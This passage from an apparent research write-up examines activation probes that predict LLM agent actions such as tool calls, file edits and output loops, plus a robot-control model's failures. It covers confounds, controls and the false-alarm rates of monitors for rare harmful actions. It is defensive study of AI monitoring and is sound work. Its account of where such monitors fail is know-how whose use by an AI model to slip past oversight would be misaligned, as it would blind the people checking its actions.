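A probe can predict an action well by detecting the situations in which the action usually happens. Suppose an agent nearly always edits a file after it finds a bug. A probe that detects when the agent has found a bug would seem to predict edits. But it would raise a false alarm whenever the agent found a bug and obeyed an instruction not to fix it, and it would miss edits the agent made for other reasons.

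*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for six models, using probes trained on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted whether the model needed a tool, meaning that it had failed to answer without one, rather than whether it would call one.

Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose a sentence for the start of the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The method is useful, but it works by changing the text, so it doesn't test whether the model itself uses the signal the probe reads. The probe may also rely partly on how hard the question looks. A probe trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones did somewhat worse at a similar number of calls, but they acknowledge that this doesn't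 rule out cues about difficulty.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic questions, models either called a calculator they didn't need or didn't call one they needed in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B did so in 41.7% of cases, mostly by calling the calculator for problems it could solve alone. Even a perfect probe for need would therefore have mispredicted Qwen3-8B's action that often.

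The two probes' directions were partly aligned in some middle layers but nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last prompt position, where the model produces its next token. So predicting an action requires training and testing the probe on the action itself.

A classifier that sees only the text is another useful control. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal which tool a request calls for. A separate model that saw only the request did about as well, so the hidden states may describe only what the user asked for.

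The same problem arises with robots. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images. When they covered part of the image with a black rectangle, the robot's success rate fell from 57% to 17%. They trained a probe to recognize the last steps before a failure, and within failed runs it separated these steps from the others with an AUROC of 0.972.

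All the images in this comparison had the black rectangle, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting it. But the training and test runs started from the same object positions, so the probe may have detected a familiar scene from late in the task. This is more likely because the researchers labeled the end of the run as the moment of failure when no specific error occurred.

The probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 on images that were shifted sideways instead of covered. This is still better than guessing, so the probe had learned more than the effect of one black rectangle. But it could be detecting general image quality or progress through the task. A better test would use new starting positions and compare the probe with a classifier given only the images.

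These are the main controls and what they revealed:

| Control | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare commands of the same type | Does the probe only recognize the tool or type of command? | The file probe still had an AUROC of 0.986 |
| Use a classifier that reads only text | Does the text already give the answer? | Yes for which tool a request needs, only partly for file changes |
| Label the situation and the action separately | Do they go together? | Often not, in tool use |
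| Test in new conditions | Has the probe learned one kind of scene? | The robot probe fell from 0.972 to 0.689 |
| Change the signal during a run | Does the model use it? | Yes for tool calls, though not in every case |

A hospital alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows what can happen without such controls. In a study cited by De Negri and colleagues, the alarm's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before doctors had begun to test or treat for it. The system had apparently learned partly from the doctors' suspicions.

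For language models, a strict test would run the same prompt many times and compare the runs in which the model acts with those in which it doesn't. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states are the same in every run, so a probe can only estimate how likely the action is. If the probe can distinguish the runs after they diverge but before the action, the prompt can't explain its success. The text generated since the prompt still could, so the test should also compare the probe with a classifier that reads that text.

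### False alarms when harmful actions are rare

Even a probe that reads the right signal can produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, r the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. For every million actions, it would produce these results:

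| Harmful actions | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 or 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

If harmful actions are 1 in 10,000 and a person needs a minute to check each alarm, finding the 95 real cases would take about 168 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in testing, researchers would need about 30,000 harmless examples to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.01%.

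The file probe flagged 10 of 600 (1.7%) harmless calls made under the instruction not to edit. At that rate, the full set of 2,110 such calls would produce about 35 alarms, all of them false because the model never changed a file in those runs.

A low false-alarm rate per action can still produce a high rate per task. The agent made about 26 calls per run. If each call has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 23% of harmless runs will have at least one. When warning of loops, PREWARN avoids this problem by setting the limit for whole responses.

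Loops are much more common than most harmful actions, but false alarms are a problem for loops too. In the main test, about 32 of every 1,000 Apertus responses contained a loop. The probe on the unmodified model would warn of about 21 of these loops before they started and raise false alarms on about 54 healthy responses.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Restarting a response wastes little work, but stopping an agent in the middle of a long task may waste a lot. A second check on the flagged actions can also remove many of the false alarms. In the example with 1 harmful action in 10,000, suppose this check catches 90% of the harmful actions the monitor flagged and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain per million actions.

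File changes can be checked exactly. Sarfati recommends combining the probe with a write-protected copy of the project or a comparison of the files before and after each command. Either would also catch the indirect changes that the probe misses.
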